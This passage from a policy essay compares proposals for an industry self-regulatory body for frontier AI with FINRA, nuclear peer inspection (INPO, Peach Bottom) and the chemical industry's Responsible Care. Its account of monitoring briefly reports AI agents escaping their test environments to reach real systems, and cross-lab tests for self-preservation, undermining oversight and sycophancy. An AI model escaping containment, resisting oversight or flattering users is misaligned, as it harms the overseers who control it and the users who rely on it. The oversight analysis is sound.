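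The Trump administration was considering a similar body that month, an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and the plan could still change. The most recent design is SAFA, the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned to set up without government oversight after a draft executive order stalled.

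| | Thomas | Hassabis | Administration's plan | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Companies above legal thresholds, such as computing power, revenue and research spending | Nobody at first; later, any developer that wants to release a frontier model in the US | Unclear | Undecided |
| Board | One seat per member, plus independent directors whom the agency approves | Mostly independent experts, with industry, government and open-source members | Unclear | Undecided |
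| Who pays | Members | Mostly industry | Unclear | Not reported |
| Who oversees it | A new federal agency | The federal government | The SEC | Nobody |
| Penalties | Suspension of a model, fines, a ban on operating | None at first; later, no US release for a model that fails | Unclear | Not reported |
| Last word in a dispute | The agency | Not stated | Unclear | Not reported |

In Thomas's example of how his version would work, a lab's model scores above a set level on the Forum's test for biological risk. The lab must then run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the results are inadequate, it has to add safeguards or keep the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the lab. The agency could sue if the Forum did nothing, which is an important protection against a body that goes easy on its members.

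His plan would allow fast-track updates to technical tests, much as FINRA does for minor rule changes. Full proposals would need public comment and the agency's approval, and the law would set a deadline of months. The rules could, for example, set a minimum testing period or the share of revenue a lab must spend on safety.

The body Hassabis proposes would at first develop its tests with the labs and refresh them about every three months. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

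Hassabis's plan asks labs to hand over a model "up to 30 days" before release, so 30 days is the longest notice it asks for. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, instead describes a review at least 30 days before release. Under Hassabis's wording, a lab could hand over a model two days before launch and still comply. Some tests also need far longer than a month, as Anthropic found with its laboratory trial on dangerous biology.

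Hassabis also does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, a gap similar to the missing trigger in the White House commitments of 2023. According to Kahn, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wants independent audits and a precise plan for making the rules mandatory. A deadline would be a simple improvement. For example, the tests could become compulsory after a year unless the supervising agency found that they did not work.

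The labs had a practical reason to want a standing body. In June 2026, government export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. OpenAI agreed to limit the initial launch of its next model. A lab that faces such sudden orders may well prefer a regulator with published rules, even a strict one.

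Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, who head the three labs behind SAFA, all want outsiders to test frontier models before release and a body that can limit access to models it finds too dangerous. Amodei would give the job to a public agency like the one that regulates aviation. In practice, an industry body under a public agency could look much like a public agency that hires private testers, so the important choice is whether anyone outside the industry can overrule the labs.

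### What is known about SAFA

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Hassabis had promoted the proposal again three days earlier, when he endorsed Amodei's call to slow the pace of AI development.

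The more specific claims come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports the plan to go ahead without government oversight and the hope of launching by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The tentative name, SAFA, comes from the same people. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeats the story for The Next Web but says the outlet had not verified it.

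*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article by Li (李) on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises the report in more detail. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for all the testing frontier models need.

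The group was also discussing who might run SAFA, including Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He knows the subject well, but his appointment would raise a question about independence. Li adds that the group had not yet approached everyone it was considering.

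The three companies do not appear to have announced a launch, charter, member list or penalties since then. FINRA has force because brokers must belong to it and it must answer to the SEC. If the reported plan is accurate, SAFA would borrow FINRA's functions without either requirement, so a lab could refuse to join, or leave after an unwelcome finding, and go on releasing models.

SAFA could still do some good. Labs that now report accidents in different ways, or not at all, could agree on a common form. Accredited auditors would be useful to customers, insurers and any later regulator. Li reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, so SAFA's standards may be an early version of public rules. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was less hopeful, telling The Information that companies and policymakers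 sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

### Capture by the regulated firms

Political scientists call a regulator captured when it serves the companies it is supposed to control. Industry bodies seem especially open to capture because their members fund them and help run them. Three writers for the Council on Foreign Relations compare this with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated.

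FINRA's critics say it has this problem. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over small investors. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, says its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply.

FINRA gained a new power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that deserved the label, but FINRA applied it to none in the first year. SLCG advises lawyers who litigate over securities, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers. Even so, FINRA's failure to use the power at all that year invites suspicion.

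InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* cites an analysis on the website of the law firm CSG Law, which found about 23% fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024. FINRA might have become too lenient, but Brian Rubin, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, offers other explanations in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*: the stock market had done well, there were fewer brokers to discipline, and FINRA had been settling more problems without formal cases. A low number of penalties alone doesn't show whether firms are behaving well or nobody is checking them.

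Thomas replies that capture threatens every kind of regulation. Technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and an SRO would move some of that influence into a formal process that the public could watch. He adds that the SEC has repeatedly compared the SRO model with alternatives and concluded that the model's expertise, flexibility and lower cost outweigh its weaknesses. The SEC supervises and relies on this system, so it is not a neutral judge, but it knows the system's failures well.

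Thomas's plan for the board needs to be more specific. It gives each member a seat and asks for a balance between members and independent directors, but it does not fix the numbers. A body with 12 labs would need 13 independent directors just to give outsiders a majority of one. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority, which is clearer, although his essay says only that the board would include independent experts.

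The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further and proposes that no AI company pay for the work of defining what counts as safe. The labs would instead help pay for shared testing equipment that every evaluator could use. This division is sensible because a lab gains much more from skewing the definition of safety in its favor than from skewing the design of a shared tool. The drawback is that someone else, probably the taxpayer, has to pay for the standards.

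Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, would accept only a narrow role for industry bodies, with public regulators still in charge. FINRA's history supports this view. FINRA still attracts complaints of favouritism, even though an agency can inspect it, reverse its rules and hear appeals. An AI body without such oversight would probably attract more complaints.

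### New entrants and open models

Existing firms can also use an industry body to keep others out. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reports. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. In keeping with that position, Cohere signed an international safety pledge alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories agreed to some independent testing, but it is unclear how anyone will enforce the pledge.

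Thomas thinks this danger is smaller in AI than in stockbroking. A small brokerage may struggle to pay for a compliance department, but a company that can spend billions of dollars training a frontier model can also afford to test it. New companies and their investors could object to unfair rules during the public comment period, and the supervising agency could reject those rules.

This answers the complaint about cost, but rules can exclude a rival in other ways. The clearest case is a rule that every developer must be able to withdraw its models. A company that keeps its weights private can suspend a model after a serious accident, but an open-weight developer lets anyone download the weights and run the model on their own machines, and it cannot recall those copies. The rule would therefore ban open-weight models even if it didn't mention them.

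Such a rule might be justified for the most dangerous models, since nobody can fix a mistake after release. But labs that sell access to closed models would gain from it even where it was unnecessary, so they should not decide whether to impose it. Hassabis would include open-source representatives on the board. Li reports that Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in SAFA's first round of assessments, but could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. They would then face rules that their closed competitors had written without them. Meta may not mind being left out at first, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products.

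The choice of threshold also matters. Thomas would use measures such as computing power, revenue and research spending, which an official can check before anyone tests a model, but these could miss a small company that builds a strong model cheaply. Hassabis would instead use the model's benchmark scores, which would catch that company, and would exempt every model below the frontier. But the body would choose the benchmarks, and if its largest members controlled it, they could pick tests that brought a rival under the rules or left out one of their own models. A supervising agency should therefore approve the threshold, even if it leaves the other technical details to the industry.

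Hassabis's rules would apply to any frontier model in the American market, wherever its developer was based. But Kahn points out that a foreign government could build a powerful model for its own military and ignore the American market. An open-weight model from abroad would also be hard to keep out once copies were online.

### A dozen labs instead of 3,200 brokers

FINRA's size makes it a poor guide to some of the problems an AI body would face. If a dozen labs shared the costs equally and one left, the body would lose a twelfth of its income. The loss of an average FINRA member, which pays about $310,000 a year in regulatory fees, would barely affect FINRA's income. Compulsory membership would prevent labs from leaving, but SAFA's reported design does not include it.

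Expulsion would also be more drastic for an AI body than for FINRA, which can expel a brokerage and leave its customers with thousands of others. Shutting down one of the largest AI labs would disrupt businesses around the world, so the threat of a complete ban would be hard to believe. Suspending a single model, as Thomas also proposes, is a more credible threat because the lab could go on selling its older ones. An AI body could also remove the executive who approved a forbidden release, much as FINRA regularly bars individuals.

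Judging cases would also be awkward. FINRA can choose a panellist whose firm does not compete with the accused, but with 12 labs, almost any panellist from the industry would work for a direct rival. That panellist might want to hurt a competitor, or go easy on it because their own employer could be next. Thomas would borrow safety staff from the labs to help write the audit rules, which makes good use of their knowledge, but the same people should not decide whether a competitor has broken those rules.

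Thomas argues that a public agency could watch a handful of member labs much more closely than the thousands of brokers among whom the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide. He is probably right that a company training a frontier model would be noticed, since it would have to buy a great many chips. But a lab can still hide what happens inside it, such as a poor test result or a near miss. Thomas therefore wants strong protection for whistleblowers, independent directors and an agency willing to step in.

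An AI body would need protection from spies. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that early access to every lab's models would make such a body one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. The secrets FINRA's inspectors may learn from a brokerage, by contrast, would not help a foreign army. The AI body's findings might also be too dangerous to publish, which conflicts with the openness that exposed the Nasdaq dealers. The body could publish that a model had failed and what action it had taken, and give the technical details only to officials with security clearance.

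All of this depends on an agency with enough skilled staff to disagree with the labs. An industry-funded body can pay market salaries, as both Thomas and Hassabis point out, but its public supervisor usually cannot. CAISI, the part of the government that now tests frontier models, has had trouble even keeping a leader. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months.

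## How members watch one another

A short-staffed agency could use the labs' help, and the labs have their own reason to watch one another. Suppose the five labs in the earlier example split a single $40 million fine whenever the industry misses its safety target, and agree to spend $1 million each on extra care. A lab that secretly skipped the extra care would save $1 million and add only $0.4 million to its own expected fines, leaving it $0.6 million ahead. If the others could charge a cheating lab $5 million, they would have to catch at least 12% of the cheating to make it unprofitable, or 30% if the charge were $2 million.

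Members can find out about each other in several ways, each with a blind spot.

| Channel | What it reveals | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Peer inspection | How people work, and whether managers fix known faults | Anything staff stop doing while the visitors are there |
| Cross-testing of models | How a rival's model behaves | How the lab trains, guards and decides to release its models |
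| Shared incident reports | Faults that other labs may also have | Anything a lab fails to notice or chooses not to report |
| Common auditors | How several labs compare by one standard | The auditor's own mistakes, which can recur at every client |
| Whistleblowers | What managers don't know or won't admit | Problems that nobody inside recognises or dares to report |

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

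American nuclear power companies have inspected one another for more than four decades. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to police its own standards of excellence as well as obey strict public rules. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which later studied the institute as a possible model for oil companies.

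The utilities had a strong motive to watch one another, because the country could make electricity in other ways and one more accident might have closed every nuclear plant. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes the head of Detroit Edison, who told his fellow chief executives that each company was "a hostage of every other licensee". *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes the self-regulation that followed as a surprising success. AI labs have a similar but weaker motive. An accident at one lab could bring restrictions on all of them, but businesses that rely on AI would resist giving it up.

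Around 2010, INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. FINRA, by contrast, examines brokers with its own staff. The INPO team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site, and one or two more writing and reviewing its findings. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes.

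Inspectors borrowed from other plants know the work and can take good ideas back to their own plants. They might also go easy on a plant whose staff could inspect theirs next year. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) of inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and questions whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

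INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives privately and shows them every site's grade. Anyone with a 4 has to explain it on the spot. Rees quotes one chief executive who said that those with the top grades "puff up" while those at the bottom feel uneasy. The executive called the method "management by embarrassment". Jim von Suskil, who was in charge of nuclear oversight at NRG Energy, told Claims Journal (2010) that the executives challenge one another about their decisions and how they will improve.

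Embarrassment works best when members have little to gain from each other's failures. In INPO's early years, most utilities served separate regions at regulated prices, so a bad grade for a utility in Ohio brought no customers to one in Georgia. An AI executive, by contrast, could use a rival's bad grade to win customers.

Sites with better grades also pay lower insurance premiums. The utilities jointly own the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage at their own sites, while a separate liability pool covers harm to the public. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover. No utility had left by the time of the oil spill inquiry.

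### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

INPO made its reputation at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that Philadelphia Electric ran and partly owned. Zack Pate, INPO's president, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator.

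In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining. A year later, they gave it a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", wrote again because management had been so defensive, and met him privately in April 1986. The NRC had similar worries, and that June it imposed a $200,000 penalty for operators' errors. INPO inspected the plant again in October, saw some improvement, and raised the grade to 4.

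That was too generous. In late 1986, the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators on each shift and make them more professional. The engineers told management about the operators' conduct and, when that did no good, told the NRC. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) records that the NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987, after its investigators checked the information they had received. Witnesses interviewed by the company described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights, and on one occasion everyone in the control room was asleep.

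The oil spill commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate, in his letter, attributes it to reports of sleeping operators. His chronology gives no indication that INPO's inspectors had caught anyone asleep, probably because operators would stay awake while 20 visitors were at the plant. The commission also says that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom received a 5 after the December 1985 inspection and the NRC did not close it until 15 months later.

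INPO did better at explaining what had gone wrong. The company blamed the plant and its operators, but Pate told the board committee in August 1987 that head office had not changed. He said the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but the improvements probably wouldn't last. A five-member industry panel agreed. In September, INPO rated the plant 5 again. The chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about these problems when he had just reorganised the company.

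In his letter to the board, Pate called the affair "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and held head office responsible. He asked the company to send copies of it to the plant's other owners, the insurer and senior officials at the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a watchdog group. Taylor and Wolak report that the board moved the top managers into "early retirement" and that their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

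INPO could diagnose the problem, shame the executives and appeal to the board, but it had no legal power to close the plant. Its warnings achieved little for more than two years, and Austin resigned only after the NRC had kept the plant shut for ten months. The NRC also used INPO's work, declining petitioners' request for formal hearings into the origins of the problems partly because INPO's report already dealt with them.

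### Did peer inspection make reactors safer?

American reactors became more reliable after 1979. They produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. The risk of an unplanned shutdown also fell, most of all at the plants that had been worst, as one would expect if peers were pressing the laggards to improve. But the NRC also changed its oversight after the accident, companies with several plants took over smaller operators, and some states began to reward plants for running more of the time. Taylor and Wolak treat INPO as a major cause among several, and no one can tell from the figures how much of the improvement it produced.

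Peer inspection also failed at least once on a serious matter. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid had eaten a cavity into the reactor's steel lid. GAO (2004), the auditing arm of Congress, called this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on earlier experience. GAO reproduces a picture of rust and acid on the lid that an NRC inspector saw in 2000. Peer inspection adds little protection if the peer inspectors and the regulator's inspectors underestimate the same danger.

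Good industry inspectors may tempt a regulator to do less. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. It also cites a GAO finding that plant operators, not the NRC, first identified all 16 significant events at reactors in 1993. POGO takes this finding as evidence of a weak regulator, but it also shows how much even a strict regulator depends on insiders.

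Competition has since put more strain on the arrangement. Many plants now sell power at market prices. In Texas, these reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, while a reactor's running costs were about $15. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that stopped for a safety check would lose nearly $3 million an hour. Taylor and Wolak warn that such prices could tempt an owner to keep running a reactor that should stop. AI labs face similar pressure whenever a rival is about to release a model.

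### Labs that test each other's models

AI labs have tried peer inspection on a small scale. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results that August. The models tested were already public, but some of their safeguards were switched off for the tests (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Anthropic tested, among other things, whether a model would help people do harm, try to preserve itself, or undermine oversight.

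OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and the results were somewhat unflattering to both. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did about as well as Anthropic's own models, but that Anthropic worried about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Every model Anthropic tested except o3 was to some degree sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025) describes the overall results as mixed.

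Neither lab could make the other change or withdraw a model, so a bad result led only to publicity. OpenAI (2025) pointed out that it had since launched GPT-5, which it said was much less sycophantic. The models were also already in public use, and each lab tested the other's without seeing how they were developed. The exercise was still worth doing because a lab can train its models to do well on its own tests without meaning to, and a rival's tests are less familiar.

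In September 2026, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that labs test one another's models. To prevent harm, they would need access before release. That would show each lab what its rival was about to sell and give it a chance to delay the launch by finding fault. Two labs that regularly tested each other might instead go easy on each other in return for the same treatment. Choosing testers at random and having a third lab repeat the most serious tests would each make such deals harder. An outside body should receive the results directly, because a lab that gets a rival's bad result in private may bargain over it.

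### Outsiders inside the lab

Dario Amodei proposed a different approach that month in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for embedding outside evaluators in the labs. Anthropic committed to taking them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could see much more than a rival with access to a finished model, including whether a lab cut its testing short to meet a launch date.

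Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, offers a way to count the difference. He adds up the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, but gives more weight to testers with more independence and better access:

CRTH = Σ hᵢ · ιᵢ · αᵢ

CRTH stands for cumulative red-team hours. For each tester i, h is the number of hours, ι (iota) is a score for independence of up to 1, and α is a score for access. Mehta suggests an α of 0.2 for someone with only an ordinary customer's access to a model, and 1 for someone who can examine its internal workings. A fully independent tester would then need 5,000 hours of customer access to match 1,000 hours of full access. Mehta calls the weights placeholders, and a long test is not necessarily a good one, but the formula makes it harder for a lab to boast about outside testing when the testers had little access.

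The General Electric engineers at Peach Bottom were embedded evaluators of a sort, and they succeeded where INPO's inspectors had failed. They were there on ordinary days and could report what they saw to an agency with the power to close the plant. Amodei's evaluators will need the same freedom. Both labs' promises are voluntary, so if the evaluators can report only to the company, the company will decide what to do about a bad finding.

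Pate thought, however, that the operators had probably behaved worse because they resented the engineers. He also objected to the company's later plans for extra monitors and review groups, which he thought would weaken the managers who were supposed to be in charge. His objections are a reason to keep evaluators out of day-to-day decisions, but they are a weak argument against having evaluators on site.

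*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal system with four levels of assurance. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. This is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as the minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

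Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might examine a model's internals, training process and computing budget, read records of safety decisions, and interview staff. The company's board and executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. An unfavorable report would not itself bring a penalty, but it could cost the company money if, as Brundage and colleagues want, governments required audits from companies that sell them AI and insurers helped fund checks on the quality of audits. The external auditors that six companies promised under the White House Accord could, in principle, work at any of these levels.

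Audits also go out of date. A company can change a model, or the software around it, days after the auditors leave, so INPO's two-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind it stop being true, with automated checks between the main audits.

### Several labs with one contractor

In 2026, AI agents at more than one lab escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems. Several labs had relied on the same testing contractor, Irregular, so their checks were less independent of one another than they looked. This does not prove that Irregular was at fault, since a lab also has to supervise its own tests.

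Suppose each contractor has a 10% chance of making a certain mistake when it sets up a test. If five labs use five independent contractors, there is a 41% chance that at least one lab has the problem, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five do. If all five use the same contractor and the same set-up, the chance that any lab has the problem falls to 10%, but then every lab has it. Sharing a contractor therefore makes failures rarer, but much more widespread when they occur. It also removes a useful warning, because labs with different contractors can compare results and ask why one of them found a weakness that the others missed.

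The labs can keep sharing contractors, who learn a good deal from seeing several companies. The labs could have a second firm check the isolation of the most dangerous tests, and require a contractor that finds a mistake at one client to warn the others at once. Confidentiality clauses may otherwise hinder such warnings. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a body to audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

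Shared incident reports would help with weaknesses of this kind. INPO removes plant names from the useful lessons of its inspections and posts them on a private site for the whole industry. Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse to which labs and outside testers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs that a model is escaping control. The clearinghouse would pass each report to a group of specialists responsible for fixing the problem. His example is a trick that defeats one lab's safeguards and also works on similar systems at other labs that have not yet noticed it. The system would begin as a voluntary pilot, since the agencies he has in mind cannot currently compel labs to report, and labs with serious problems to hide will therefore report the least.

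### Candour and concealment

INPO at first sent its evaluations to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and concluded that the inspectors were "pulling their punches", because chief executives worried about the risks of harsh written criticism. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. Ellis, a later chief executive of INPO, lists confidentiality among the reasons for its success. He isn't neutral, but the Peach Bottom papers support Rees's conclusion that inspectors held back in their reports. In January 1985, INPO told the company that it did not put subjective comments in its reports, then supplied some separately, including the warning that turned out to matter most, that managers were unwilling to confront poor work.

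This candour requires secrecy, so people who live near a plant cannot find out its grade. Edwards explains in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* that INPO has shared reports with the NRC since 1982. A campaign group asked the NRC for copies, sued after the agency refused in 1984, and lost in 1992. According to ELR's summary of the decision, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the court held that the agency could withhold commercial information that a firm provides voluntarily and would not normally publish. That reasoning may not cover reports that a lab must hand over by law, so a compulsory AI scheme would need its own rules on what stays secret.

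Secrecy becomes more dangerous when the whole group suffers for one member's failure. Every nuclear utility had a reason to keep the problems at Peach Bottom quiet. Pate still asked the company to show his letter to the NRC, which is evidence that an industry body won't always protect its members. But he did so nine months after the NRC had closed the plant, when there was much less to hide. His chronology includes no special warning from INPO to the NRC before the shutdown, though the NRC already had access to INPO's ordinary reports.

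The company withheld from INPO and the industry panel some of what its own interviews had revealed. When a panel member asked for the interview records, the company agreed to let someone from the panel read them the following month but refused to show them to INPO. It gave in only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. Even then, one INPO manager had to read seven inches of paper at the company's headquarters. An AI body's membership rules should give it a right to such records, so that it doesn't have to bargain for them during a crisis.

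A right to records will not help if the members agree to keep a failure from the government. If each of the five labs must pay the full $40 million after a miss, instead of a share of it, all of them have a strong reason to keep quiet. The state could waive the fine for the first lab to report the failure, so that any lab that expected the truth to emerge would save $40 million by reporting before the others. The offer would do little if all five were confident that nobody else could find out, so employees and embedded evaluators would still need a way to go straight to an official, as the engineers at Peach Bottom did.

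## Penalties when one member or the whole group falls short

If an employee tells an official that a lab skipped some of its safety tests, the obvious response is to punish the lab. But a scheme could also penalise every member, as a shared fine does, or the industry body for missing the problem. After the odd-eighths scandal, for example, the brokers' association had to spend $100 million on better supervision.

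Sometimes a government charges a whole industry because it cannot identify the offenders. American officials could not establish which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so the government imposed a clean-up fee on all chemical producers (Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, 2008).

The scheme also has to specify whether it penalizes broken rules, accidents or missed group targets. Punishing a lab for breaking a rule lets officials act before anyone gets hurt, but a badly designed rule will lead to penalties for the wrong conduct. Punishing accidents leaves labs free to choose their own precautions, but a careless lab that gets lucky goes unpunished. A penalty for missing a group target can address harm that nobody can trace to a particular lab, but it also falls on careful labs.

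| Penalty | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Needs no legal power | Has little effect on a firm whose customers don't care |
| Fine | Can match the size of the harm | A rich firm may treat it as a running cost |
| Suspension of a model | Removes the danger at once | Customers lose the model too |
| Expulsion from the industry body | Protects the reputation of the other members | Frees the offender from the rules if membership is voluntary |
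| Halt to research or training | Can prevent harm before release | Helps any rival that keeps working |

### A safety programme without penalties

In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the whole chemical industry was already falling, and dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association made all its members adopt Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

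Responsible Care required companies to have certain procedures but let them set their own targets. Members had to keep reducing waste, but could decide by how much. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender, but by the time of the study it had never expelled anyone for falling short.

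To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the pollution reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

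The firms that joined were larger and better known, but they polluted more than similar firms. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher than before, while members' was only about 2 points higher. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could report a large cut in emissions while falling behind its competitors.

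King and Lenox are cautious about saying that the programme made firms worse. When they controlled for each firm's permanent characteristics, the gap in relative performance was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier. The evidence is stronger that the programme produced no visible benefit for members.

Members' slow progress may also be a reason for joining rather than a result of it, because a company might join when it expects to have trouble cutting its pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the two by looking for factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at a given plant. In an example from their earlier draft, political pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade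 Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme even though nobody in Louisiana had complained.

The published study followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners joined Responsible Care raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant in the sample was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the difference equals about four years of average reductions. The earlier draft, which measured pollution relative to each plant's workforce, found no significant effect on average and an increase of 7–9% in some analyses. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither the published study nor the draft found that the programme reduced pollution.

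Membership could plausibly make a company less careful. King and Lenox call the programme a possible "smoke screen" because it made good and bad firms look alike. After an accident, a careless member could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed normal industry practice. Without inspections or penalties, a company could get this protection for little more than the membership fee and some paperwork.

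The main evidence in the programme's favour is a fall in accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that joining prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members' plants with similar ones outside the programme instead gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even this smaller reduction would have saved about $180 million a year.

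A likely reason for the difference is that accidents hurt the company that has them. An explosion destroys its equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Advice from other members helps a firm that already wants to prevent explosions, but it gives the firm no reason to pay for cleaner air. AI labs may likewise need only shared advice to prevent failures that would ruin their own products, but they will need penalties to prevent failures that mainly harm other people.

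### How Responsible Care protected the industry's reputation

The public can impose a group penalty without the state. If one company's accident makes investors expect boycotts or stricter laws, every company in the industry loses value. Barnett and King cite research in which General Motors lost more when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars than the recalling company did. An AI lab may therefore be wrong to expect to gain customers from a rival's disaster.

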